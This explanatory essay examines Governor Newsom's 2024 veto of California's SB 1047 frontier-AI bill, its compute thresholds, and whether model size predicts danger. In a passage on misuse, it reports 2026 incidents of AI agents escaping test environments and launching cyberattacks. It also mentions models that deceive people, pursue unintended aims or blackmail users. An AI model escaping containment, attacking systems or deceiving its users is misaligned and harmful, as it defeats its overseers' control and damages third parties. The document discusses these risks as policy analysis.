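# Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047

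## SB 1047 and the governor's choice in September 2024

On 29 September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. SB 1047 would have put safety duties on the companies that build the largest AI models, to prevent catastrophes such as attacks with biological weapons or cyberattacks on power grids. The law would have had unusual reach because, as Newsom wrote in his veto message, printed in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024), California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly to the bill's use of size and cost to decide which models to regulate. A year later he signed SB 53, a different law aimed at large AI developers.

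Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, his office listed three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode Justice. Wiener had proposed an outline of such a law in September 2023, as SB 294.

That same month, Newsom issued Executive Order N-12-23 on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or computer code. The order applied to state agencies, not private developers. It required agencies to develop guardrails for their own use of AI, and they also began to analyse how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure. On September 20, 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 892, which would have set a standard for the automated decision systems that the state buys, partly because he thought it would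 disrupt the agencies' existing work. Nine days later, he cited the infrastructure analyses in his message on SB 1047.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems usually did one job. SB 1047 had "frontier" in its title but did not define it. The bill's legal category was the "covered model", and a developer could work out largely by arithmetic whether a model qualified.

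An AI model contains a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a developer runs huge amounts of data through it and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions, and the total number of these operations is the model's training compute. Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

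SB 1047 set its computing threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill also had rules for "computing clusters", which it defined as linked machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters never quite reach full capacity, so they would take longer.

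### Which models the bill covered

The final text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The developer was to make a reasonable estimate of this cost, which excluded salaries and data, from average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

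The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that Wiener's compute threshold mirrored the one in President Biden's executive order on AI. The firm also contrasted SB 1047 with Colorado's approach, which regulates AI by business sector or application. Newsom's case against the bill came to centre on this contrast between a model's size and how people use it.

SB 1047 had a separate rule for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data, typically to adapt it to a task. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have legally become the developer of a new covered model. If it used less compute than that, the original developer would have kept the developer's duties under the bill.

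SB 1047 would have required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The agency had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed likely to cause critical harm, along with thresholds in federal rules and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers. If it missed the first deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force until it acted. The dollar amounts would rise with inflation, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that the agency had no power to change them. However far it lowered the compute thresholds, the bill would therefore not have covered a new model that cost $20 million to train. This limit is relevant to Newsom's complaint that smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

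An early draft had been less rigid. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed could also cover a model based on a reasonable expectation about it, rather than a count of its operations. The final text omitted this second criterion.

SB 1047 would have affected few companies. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a sympathetic reading of the whole bill, Zvi Mowshowitz summarized its scope as companies that trained a model with $100 million of compute, spent $10 million or more fine-tuning one, or rented out a very large computing cluster. The campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* likewise said most AI startups would have few or no new duties. The thresholds were clear, but critics disputed how light the burden would be.

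### What developers would have had to do

The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included losses on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. A covered model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it, and harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

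SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol explaining how they would test for critical harm. They would have had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and other sensitive passages removed. The bill would also have required them to assess each model before release and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the state's attorney general. They could not have silenced or punished employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. The bill would have allowed the attorney general to sue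 developers that broke the rules, and created a Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations and guidance under the act.

Some of these provisions were narrower than their reputation suggested. The full shutdown requirement, which newspapers called a "kill switch", applied only to training and to models and copies that the developer controlled. It did not cover copies that other people had downloaded and were running on their own machines. The largest fines applied only where a violation had caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, so even for the cheapest covered model, a first fine could be about $10 million. The general standard was "reasonable care", and a court could compare a developer's protocol with those of companies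 with comparable models.

The governor would have had a good deal of say over how the bill worked. He would have appointed five of the Board's nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the Board would have had to approve any new compute threshold before it took effect.

The bill had two provisions beyond its rules for developers. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. It would also have had the state plan a public cloud service, CalCompute, for researchers and startups, but only if the Legislature budgeted money for it.

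### From introduction to the final votes

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The Senate passed it on 21 May by 32 votes to 1, according to Maria Bustamante's summary for the European Audiovisual Observatory. Opposition grew over the summer, and Wiener made concessions. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined would have created a Frontier Model Division, a new office to oversee developers. In mid-August, after advice from industry, Wiener dropped the division and the bill's penalty for perjury.

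The Assembly voted 48–16 for the bill on 28 August, with Democrats and Republicans on both sides. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024), lists the members who voted for and against by name. Some published accounts instead give the count as 41–9. That may have been a running count from before every member had voted, since an ordinary bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly, but this is a guess.

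Because the Assembly had passed an amended bill, the Senate had to vote again. It approved the final version on 29 August by 30 votes to 9. Eight more senators voted against the bill than in May, even though some of the duties it imposed had since been removed.

### The governor's options

Under Article IV of the state constitution, reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, a California governor can sign a bill, veto it by returning it with his objections to the house where it began, or let it become law by doing neither before the deadline. He normally has 12 days, and 30 at certain times of the year, according to the California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)*. The deadline for bills from the end of the 2024 session was 30 September.

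A US president can sometimes block a bill at the end of a session by taking no action, but in California a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it. Newsom therefore had to veto SB 1047 to stop it. The bill reached his office at 3 p.m. on 9 September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), which left him three weeks to decide. He could have let it become law without his signature. Governors seldom do this, CalMatters (2024) reports, and Newsom did not.

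Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate, according to the California State Capitol Museum. SB 1047 had passed the Senate with 30 votes, three more than an override required. It had passed the Assembly with 48, six too few, though 13 of the 77 members who answered the roll that day did not vote on the bill. But the Legislature does not have to take up a veto. According to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*, it has 60 calendar days to consider one, not counting joint recesses, and may let the time run out. Overrides are rare. In early October SB 1047 was number 62 of 66 vetoed bills in the Senate's file, and the 30 November deadline passed without an override.

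The veto was also routine in one respect. Newsom vetoed nearly 16 percent of the roughly 1,200 bills that reached him in 2024, compared with 15 percent in 2023 and less than 8 percent in 2021, according to the Mountain View Voice (2025). CalMatters reports that the usual explanations for a veto are that the governor thinks a bill is bad policy, redundant or too expensive, but that he also blocks bills because they are controversial or because powerful interests oppose them. SB 1047 was controversial, and it had powerful opponents as well as prominent supporters, who appealed to him publicly until the end. The veto alone is therefore weak evidence of his motive, and his stated reasons need to be checked against the evidence.

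The main dates from August to the veto were these:

- 15 August: Wiener agrees to substantial amendments. LegiScan dates the resulting text 19 August.
- 22 August: date of the last amended version.
- 28 August: the Assembly passes the bill, 48–16.
- 29 August: the Senate approves the Assembly's changes, 30–9.
- 3 September: date of the enrolled text, the final version for the governor.
- 9 September: the bill reaches Newsom.
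- 20 September: Newsom vetoes SB 892, the bill on the state's own purchases of automated decision systems.
- 29 September: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, one day before the deadline.

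## What the veto message argues

Two paragraphs of the short veto message contain most of its criticism of SB 1047. Newsom (2024) opened by saying the bill would require developers of large models, and the companies that supply their computing power, to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. He added that it would establish the Board of Frontier Models "to oversee the development of these models." This overstates the Board's role. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have had the Board approve regulations and guidance, not inspect or license particular models.

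Newsom then praised other AI bills of the session as "thoughtful proposals" about "current, rapidly evolving risks", including deepfakes, threats to privacy and disruption at work. He later called SB 1047 "well-intentioned". He said the key to the debate was whether the law should select models by the money and computation used to develop them, or whether the state should "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

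Regulating by risk makes more sense than regulating by size alone, but that was not quite the choice in SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most of the bill's supporters treated the compute threshold as a rough proxy for the next generation of frontier models. The threshold only determined which developers would have to assess whether their models could cause critical harm.

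Newsom went on to make five objections, some only briefly. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones. He objected that it applied strict standards to large systems even when they did simple things, and that it did not account for where a system is used, what it decides or what data it handles. He also said the bill was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI and might hold back innovation.

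Newsom's objection about innovation comes after a dash at the end of the sentence about small models, where it does not fit the grammar. He presumably meant that the bill might curtail innovation, since a small dangerous model would be unlikely to. He gave no example and did not explain how this would happen, but he returned to the point near the end of the message, where he wrote of not "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology".

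The demand for a trajectory analysis, apparently a study of how AI capabilities change over time, concerns how the Legislature arrived at the bill more than what the bill contains. Newsom added that regulation "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The bill at least partly addressed this by providing for yearly updates to its compute thresholds, though not to its $100 million minimum, to reflect new technology and scientific literature.

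### Too few models and too many uses

Newsom did not set out his other three objections step by step. In fuller form they run roughly like this:

- *Small models.* SB 1047 covers only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialized ones may prove just as dangerous. Therefore the bill may leave dangerous models alone while the public believes that the state has the technology under control.
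- *Basic functions.* SB 1047 holds large systems to strict standards whatever they do. Some of what they do is too simple to be risky (Newsom left this step unstated). Therefore the bill burdens harmless uses of AI.
- *Deployment context.* The risk of an AI system depends on whether it works in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. SB 1047 considers none of this. Therefore the bill does not follow real risk.

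In his argument about small models, Newsom was almost right about what the bill covered. The one exception is that the bill would have barred a company with a covered model from silencing employees who warned the authorities about any dangerous AI model, covered or not. Whether small models are that dangerous is a technical question, and Newsom wrote only that they "may emerge" as that dangerous.

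The argument is weak where it claims that the bill could falsely reassure the public. Any law that deals with part of a problem could do that, including the bills on "specific, known risks" that Newsom had just signed. The obvious remedy is to extend the law or be frank about its limits. This concern justifies a veto only if a partial law is worse than none, perhaps because legislators would consider the matter closed. Newsom did not argue this, and he offered no evidence of what Californians would have believed.

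Newsom's concern about small models implies that the law should cover more, while his concern about basic functions implies that it should cover less. The two concerns are compatible if size is the wrong thing to measure, because a size threshold can miss dangerous small models and cover large ones used for harmless tasks. Newsom thought size was the wrong measure and pointed to deployment context as the alternative. His staff gave that point the most prominence. In a press release from the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), they wrote that the bill fell short of a "flexible, comprehensive solution" and quoted only the passage of the message on context and basic functions.

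For everyday harms, a rule based on deployment context could satisfy both complaints. It would cover a small model that helps decide who gets medical treatment, but not a large one that corrects spelling.

Regulating AI by its deployment context works much worse for catastrophic harms. The kind of small model that would best support Newsom's warning is a specialized biology model that could help someone design a pathogen. Its developer might put it online for anyone to download and use for any purpose. The model would then have no particular deployment context, and someone planning an attack would not register one. A rule for high-risk environments might cover every university laboratory that uses the model and still not cover the attacker.

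"Dangerous" has two meanings here. Whether a system makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data matters a great deal for harms such as an unfair loan refusal or a leaked medical record, but far less for a chemical weapon attack. SB 1047 dealt only with harms on the scale of such an attack.

### What the bill regulated

Newsom's statement that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" is only indirectly true. The bill set no standards for functions. Its main duties concerned critical harm and fell on developers, mostly before they trained or released a model. These duties applied whatever the model was for, so a developer that planned to sell only a spelling checker would have needed the same kind of protocol and the same yearly audit as one with customers in the chemical industry. But the bill added no duties when someone found a new use for a model, and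 it placed none on people who simply used the finished product.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, made a similar point in a line-by-line commentary on the message. He wrote that the bill restricted only the release of unsafe models, not any functions, whereas a law organized by function is the kind that ends up burdening basic functions. He also described the bill's requirements as mostly having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. That description understates the requirements, since a developer would also have faced outside audits and a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

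The charge that the bill ignored context is more accurate. Its definition of a covered model did not depend on where the model was used. However, risk did affect how much a developer had to do. Security measures had to suit "the risks associated with the covered model", and the general standard was reasonable care. A developer that shut a model down had to consider whether this would disrupt critical infrastructure. Presumably a company whose model was very poor at chemistry and hacking could have met its duties with less work than one whose model excelled at both.

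### An email assistant and a hospital model

Suppose a company spends $150 million training a model above the compute threshold, and a small software firm builds an email assistant on top of it. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to publish a safety protocol, test the model for critical harm, be able to shut it down and hire an auditor. Within 30 days of first putting the model to use, it would also have had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The software firm would have had none of these duties, and neither would an estate agent who used the assistant to answer customers. The bill would have classed the assistant as a "covered model derivative", a copy of the model combined with other software, but left the duty of care with the company that trained the model.

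Unlike a threshold based on compute, a context-based rule could treat the same assistant differently depending on its use. It would probably require nothing for the estate agent's emails, because replies about viewing times carry little risk. It could impose requirements if a medical practice used the assistant to write to patients about their test results. AB 3030, which Newsom had already signed, requires certain health care providers to disclose their use of generative AI in messages about a patient's clinical information, according to the Office of the Governor of California.

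Suppose a startup trains a model for $2 million to help a hospital decide which patients to treat first. SB 1047 would have required nothing of the startup or the hospital, however badly the model performed. A context-based rule could require a lot. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users other than small businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services, including health care.

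California had just adopted a narrower rule of this kind, SB 1120, for health plans and insurers that use AI when reviewing whether a patient's treatment is necessary. They must base the decision on the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and the software may not replace the health care provider's decision.

The hospital model therefore shows a gap in SB 1047, if you think a law on catastrophes should also have covered hospitals. The email assistant supports Newsom's argument less well. People could also use it to write job descriptions, and Ball and Ramakrishnan read HB 1709 as so broad that an employer who used it this way might have needed an impact assessment. An employer who advertised the job on social media might have needed one too, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

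A rule about uses requires paperwork for very basic functions, and from a great many ordinary businesses. By Ball and Ramakrishnan's count, a law on frontier developers would reach five to ten American firms. Better drafting could avoid some of this burden, but a rule about uses would have to reach the users. That is hard to reconcile with Newsom's worry about innovation. Still, Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace SB 1047's trigger with one that selects companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

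### The best case for judging AI by its use

Newsom gave the context argument a few lines. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two critics of model-based safety policy, had defended it at length earlier that year in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and for what. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They concluded that it makes more sense to defend the recipient, with email scanners and lists of blocked sites.

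They reasoned the same way about biological weapons. Information on pathogens is already online, and the hard parts are obtaining the materials, growing the organisms and spreading them. Most of the questions an attacker would ask a model during this work would concern ordinary biology, so a model that could never help a bioterrorist would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) observe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that safety engineers have traditionally taken a similar approach, assessing a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Although Ball and Ramakrishnan have doubts about use-based rules, they agree that safety is often more a property of the systems and processes around a model than of the model itself.

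A mediocre model controlling a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one answering letters. If the mediocre model were also small, SB 1047 would have regulated only the brilliant one. This gives Newsom a better argument than the one in his veto message, and it applies to catastrophes as well.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay supports the veto only in part. They wanted outsiders to probe new models for early warning of dangerous capabilities, because a developer has reason not to look too hard, and they wanted companies that host models to monitor and report misuse. SB 1047's outside audits and incident reports differed in detail but addressed some of the same concerns. Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their claim mainly to misuse and thought it applied less strongly to accidents and other failures.

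They also used "context" to mean what a particular user is doing, such as where the link in the email leads, while Newsom used it to mean the setting, such as a high-risk environment, a critical decision or a store of sensitive data. A regulator can identify a setting such as a hospital, but it has no more information about a phisher's plans than the model has.

### Misuse outside the intended setting

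The reply to Newsom is that someone planning an attack will not keep to the setting the developer had in mind or obey rules about permitted uses. Mowshowitz argued that people can quickly turn a sufficiently capable general model to almost any function, and that once a developer publishes the weights, it has no control over how people use the model. Wiener told KQED that people are already trying to do the kinds of harm that SB 1047 addressed, and that the question was whether large models would make it easier for them to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. If the model behind an email assistant can give precise instructions for such an attack, somebody can ask it for them.

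*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that the same request can be harmless or harmful depending on its context, and that attackers can easily fake this context because safety systems usually infer it from the request. The paper proposes checking users instead, such as by requiring proof that they belong to a recognized institution. These checks would take context into account, as Newsom wanted, but the company providing the model would probably have to run them, which is a reason to put duties on developers.

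Some risks do not involve a malicious user. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention models that deceive people or pursue aims their developers did not intend. These traits may arise during training, and customers are unlikely to notice them. A rule for users also makes little sense if the danger is that the system will blackmail them.

Events in 2026 gave this point some support. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of testing environments, reached the open internet and carried out cyberattacks on other companies and websites. Because the agents were being tested, not used in a hospital or a bank, a rule based on the deployment setting would hardly have applied to them.

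SB 1047 would have applied only in part to these incidents. Its ban on risky releases did not cover training or reasonable evaluation. But its requirements for security, full shutdown and a safety protocol applied before training began. Developers of covered models would also have had to report behaviour that no user had requested if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Newsom could not have known of these incidents in 2024, and by the time of Kuang's report he was himself asking state agencies how to require a "kill switch".

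Defenders of the context argument can answer that an attacker still needs materials, skill and time, and that society can build defences at each of those stages. That is true, but a state can build those defences and also address safety in the model itself. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, likewise argues that some safety measures belong with the model and others with the system or setting, and that blanket statements for or against either do not help.

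SB 1047's duties were "cumulative" with those under other laws, so Newsom could have signed it alongside the health care bills. The context argument supports having the health care bills, but it is a weak reason to reject a law confined to critical harm unless the burden on developers would have outweighed the benefits. Newsom addresses that question only in the half-sentence about innovation.

### What Newsom conceded

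Newsom conceded several points to the bill's supporters. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and called for "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role where national security was at stake. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act.

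Having written this, Newsom could not base the veto on the claim that catastrophic risk is science fiction or that only the federal government should deal with it. He had also come close to describing SB 1047, whose central requirement was a written safety protocol, enforced mainly through lawsuits by the attorney general. Mowshowitz found the passage hard to reconcile with a veto. The two can be reconciled, since Newsom may have wanted protocols from other developers, or wanted them after more study, but he did not say who must adopt them or whether a law should require them.

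Newsom wrote that any California approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Read strictly, that condition is hard to reconcile with his promise not to wait for a disaster, because there is no data on the harm from a disaster that has not happened. Tests of what models can do would be another kind of evidence, and a state can collect it in advance. Newsom sought advice from an expert working group when he vetoed the bill, and in 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to put the group's recommendations into law.

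As an example of evidence-based work, Newsom cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which he placed under the "National Institute of Science and Technology". SB 1047 used the correct name, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The error doesn't affect his argument, but the bill's own reliance on the AI Safety Institute complicates it. The bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance, and the state's auditing rules and safety guidance to be consistent with it.

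### Reasons and motives

The message is good evidence of the reasons Newsom was willing to defend in public, and it commits him to positions that people can compare with his later decisions. Readers cannot tell from it which reason mattered most to him, or whether he left one out. The quality of the argument doesn't reveal this either, since people often sincerely believe bad arguments and sometimes use good ones to hide their real reasons.

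Mowshowitz tested the veto's sincerity by asking whether Newsom would have been more likely to sign the bill if it had also covered smaller models. He thought Newsom would have been less likely to sign it, and noted that only weeks earlier Newsom had voiced concern about the bill's "chilling effect". This is a strong reason to doubt that narrow coverage decided the veto. It has less force against the context argument, which Mowshowitz considered wrong but not nonsense, and which would have led to a different bill, not just a wider one. He also quoted Michael Cohen's comment that Newsom could have told Wiener's office at any stage that the bill did not go far enough. There is no record of such a request in the veto message, though it would be an odd place for one.

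## Does a model's size predict its danger?

Newsom's case against size thresholds depends partly on the premise that smaller, specialized models may prove as dangerous as the largest ones. Three claims are easy to confuse here: that small models can be dangerous, that they are as dangerous as the largest models of their time, and that size is useless for choosing which models a law should cover. The first would mean that SB 1047 had a gap, but Newsom needed either of the other two to reject size thresholds altogether.

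### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers estimate its training compute from the number of tokens and the number of parameters, another name for its weights:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to others, which takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This estimate ignores some smaller parts of the calculation, but it is accurate enough to tell whether a model is near a threshold.

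Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13), just above SB 1047's threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, three months after the veto, was trained with far less computation than the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. The model has 671 billion parameters (DeepSeek, 2024), but it is a "mixture of experts", meaning that it consists partly of many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. The calculation therefore counts only the 37 billion parameters that are active for any one token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. Wrongly counting all 671 billion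 parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the threshold.

The report also allows a rough check. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours of chip time for the main part of training, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations per second. That rate is plausible for the Nvidia H800 chips it used.

DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's full training run at $5.576 million, assuming that a chip rents for $2 an hour. This figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, as SB 1047's cost test apparently would have, since it counted only the cost of the compute used to train the model. The estimate is about one-eighteenth of the bill's $100 million minimum.

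### Size as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) made a detailed case for size thresholds before the veto. Developers can estimate compute in advance, which gives them time to protect the model against theft. A cloud company can verify the amount without seeing how the model works. The threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares startups and universities. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million.

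Models trained with more compute also tend to have greater general ability, at least when the differences in compute are large. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models from 2023, Qwen-7B scored 106 with 10^23 operations, Qwen-14B scored 112 with two and a half times as many, and GPT-4 scored between 122 and 126 with about two hundred times as many as Qwen-7B. One exception is Llama 2-70B, which used more compute than Yi-34B, released the same year, but scored four points lower.

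Heim and Koessler called compute "a very crude proxy for risk" because the two are connected through three loose relationships. More compute makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction tends to make it more capable, and a more capable model tends to be riskier. The last relationship also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

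They therefore wanted thresholds to serve as a first filter, determining which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results would then determine most of the safeguards. They compared this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then does a full risk assessment. Like Newsom, they also thought that most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. They thought discrimination in hiring, for instance, calls for rules on how people use AI.

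SB 1047 came fairly close to this design, since release depended largely on the developer's assessment of the model rather than on its size. The yearly audit and the full shutdown requirement fit the design less well, since they applied to every covered model regardless of test results. Heim and Koessler accepted some precautions based on size alone, as long as developers could later drop those that proved unnecessary.

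*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) similarly distinguishes rules about process from prohibitions. If a law only requires developers to register large models, including a safe one by mistake does little harm. A rule against deploying certain models requires carefully weighing benefits and drawbacks, and its criteria must be able to change. According to the paper, cost and compute may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves.

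Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, conceded that small models sometimes outperform larger ones. But it argued that new dangers would still probably appear first in the models with the most compute, so regulators should look there first.

### Getting more from less compute

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), the best-known critique, also came out before the veto. Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and that people overestimate how well they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Later work has mostly confirmed that the relationship is changing rapidly.

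Better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, reports that the model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. If each operation yields more capability every year, a fixed compute threshold will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models.

Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. DeepSeek did this with V3, using the outputs of one of its own reasoning models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation can produce comparable capabilities with much less compute, perhaps below a legal threshold. Fine-tuning takes even less, typically under 1 percent of the compute used for the original training.

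Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model trained with 10^25 operations might then perform like an unimproved one trained with up to 2 × 10^26. But the largest models benefit from such improvements too, so the improvements make a fixed threshold out of date more than they close the gap between small and large models.

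Finally, a model can use more computation when it answers, for example by working through many intermediate steps. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a training threshold as powerful as those above it, although a model at GPT-4's level may not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its normal run-time compute. If run-time compute counted towards the threshold, whether a model was covered would depend on how somebody used it. A developer could no longer work out its legal position before training, and the rule would begin to resemble the context-based regulation that Newsom preferred.

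By early 2026 this concern had moved beyond the fringe. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including extra computation at run time, but that larger training runs still produce better models.

Dean Ball, whose later paper with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models, added in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find ways of using less compute. This is probably true but minor, because compute is expensive enough that developers were already trying to use less.

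### Specialized biology models

Newsom's premise is strongest for specialized models. A model trained on genetic or protein data may be very good at one dangerous task and useless for everything else, so the general relationship between compute and ability is a poor guide to what it can do. In mid-2025, Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found no publicly disclosed biology models. SB 1047's threshold was ten times higher, so the bill would have missed every biology model known at the time.

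That does not make those models dangerous. The biology warnings that Bengio and colleagues describe concerned general-purpose models. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Lawmakers can still use thresholds despite the gap between a model's size and its danger. Biden's executive order set a separate, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. SB 1047 did not copy this provision.

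### DeepSeek as a test of the premise

DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models, though it was weaker on factual knowledge in English. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4o and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that DeepSeek used about a tenth as much compute for a similar result.

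DeepSeek-V3's performance counts against any tight relationship between size and ability, but it is weaker evidence against SB 1047's threshold than it may seem. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were below the threshold too, so matching them did not mean matching a covered model. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its data above 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The bill would therefore have covered no publicly known model on the day of the veto.

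Later releases make a better test. The table uses Epoch AI's compute estimates and capability scores.

| Model | Release | Training compute | Share of SB 1047's threshold | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21% | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 500% | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 66% | 150 |
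| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute. GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored slightly higher and apparently also used less compute than the threshold. The scores have a margin of error of several points and the two largest compute figures are guesses, but the 86-fold gap would still be large even if those guesses were far off.

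The pattern continued in 2026. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens, or about 9.4 × 10^24 operations. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the largest open-weight model of its time (one that anyone can download and run), with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Moonshot probably used fewer than 10^26 operations to train K3, since reaching that number would have taken about 160 trillion tokens, five times the figure DeepSeek gives for V4-Pro.

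### Small models and the most capable ones

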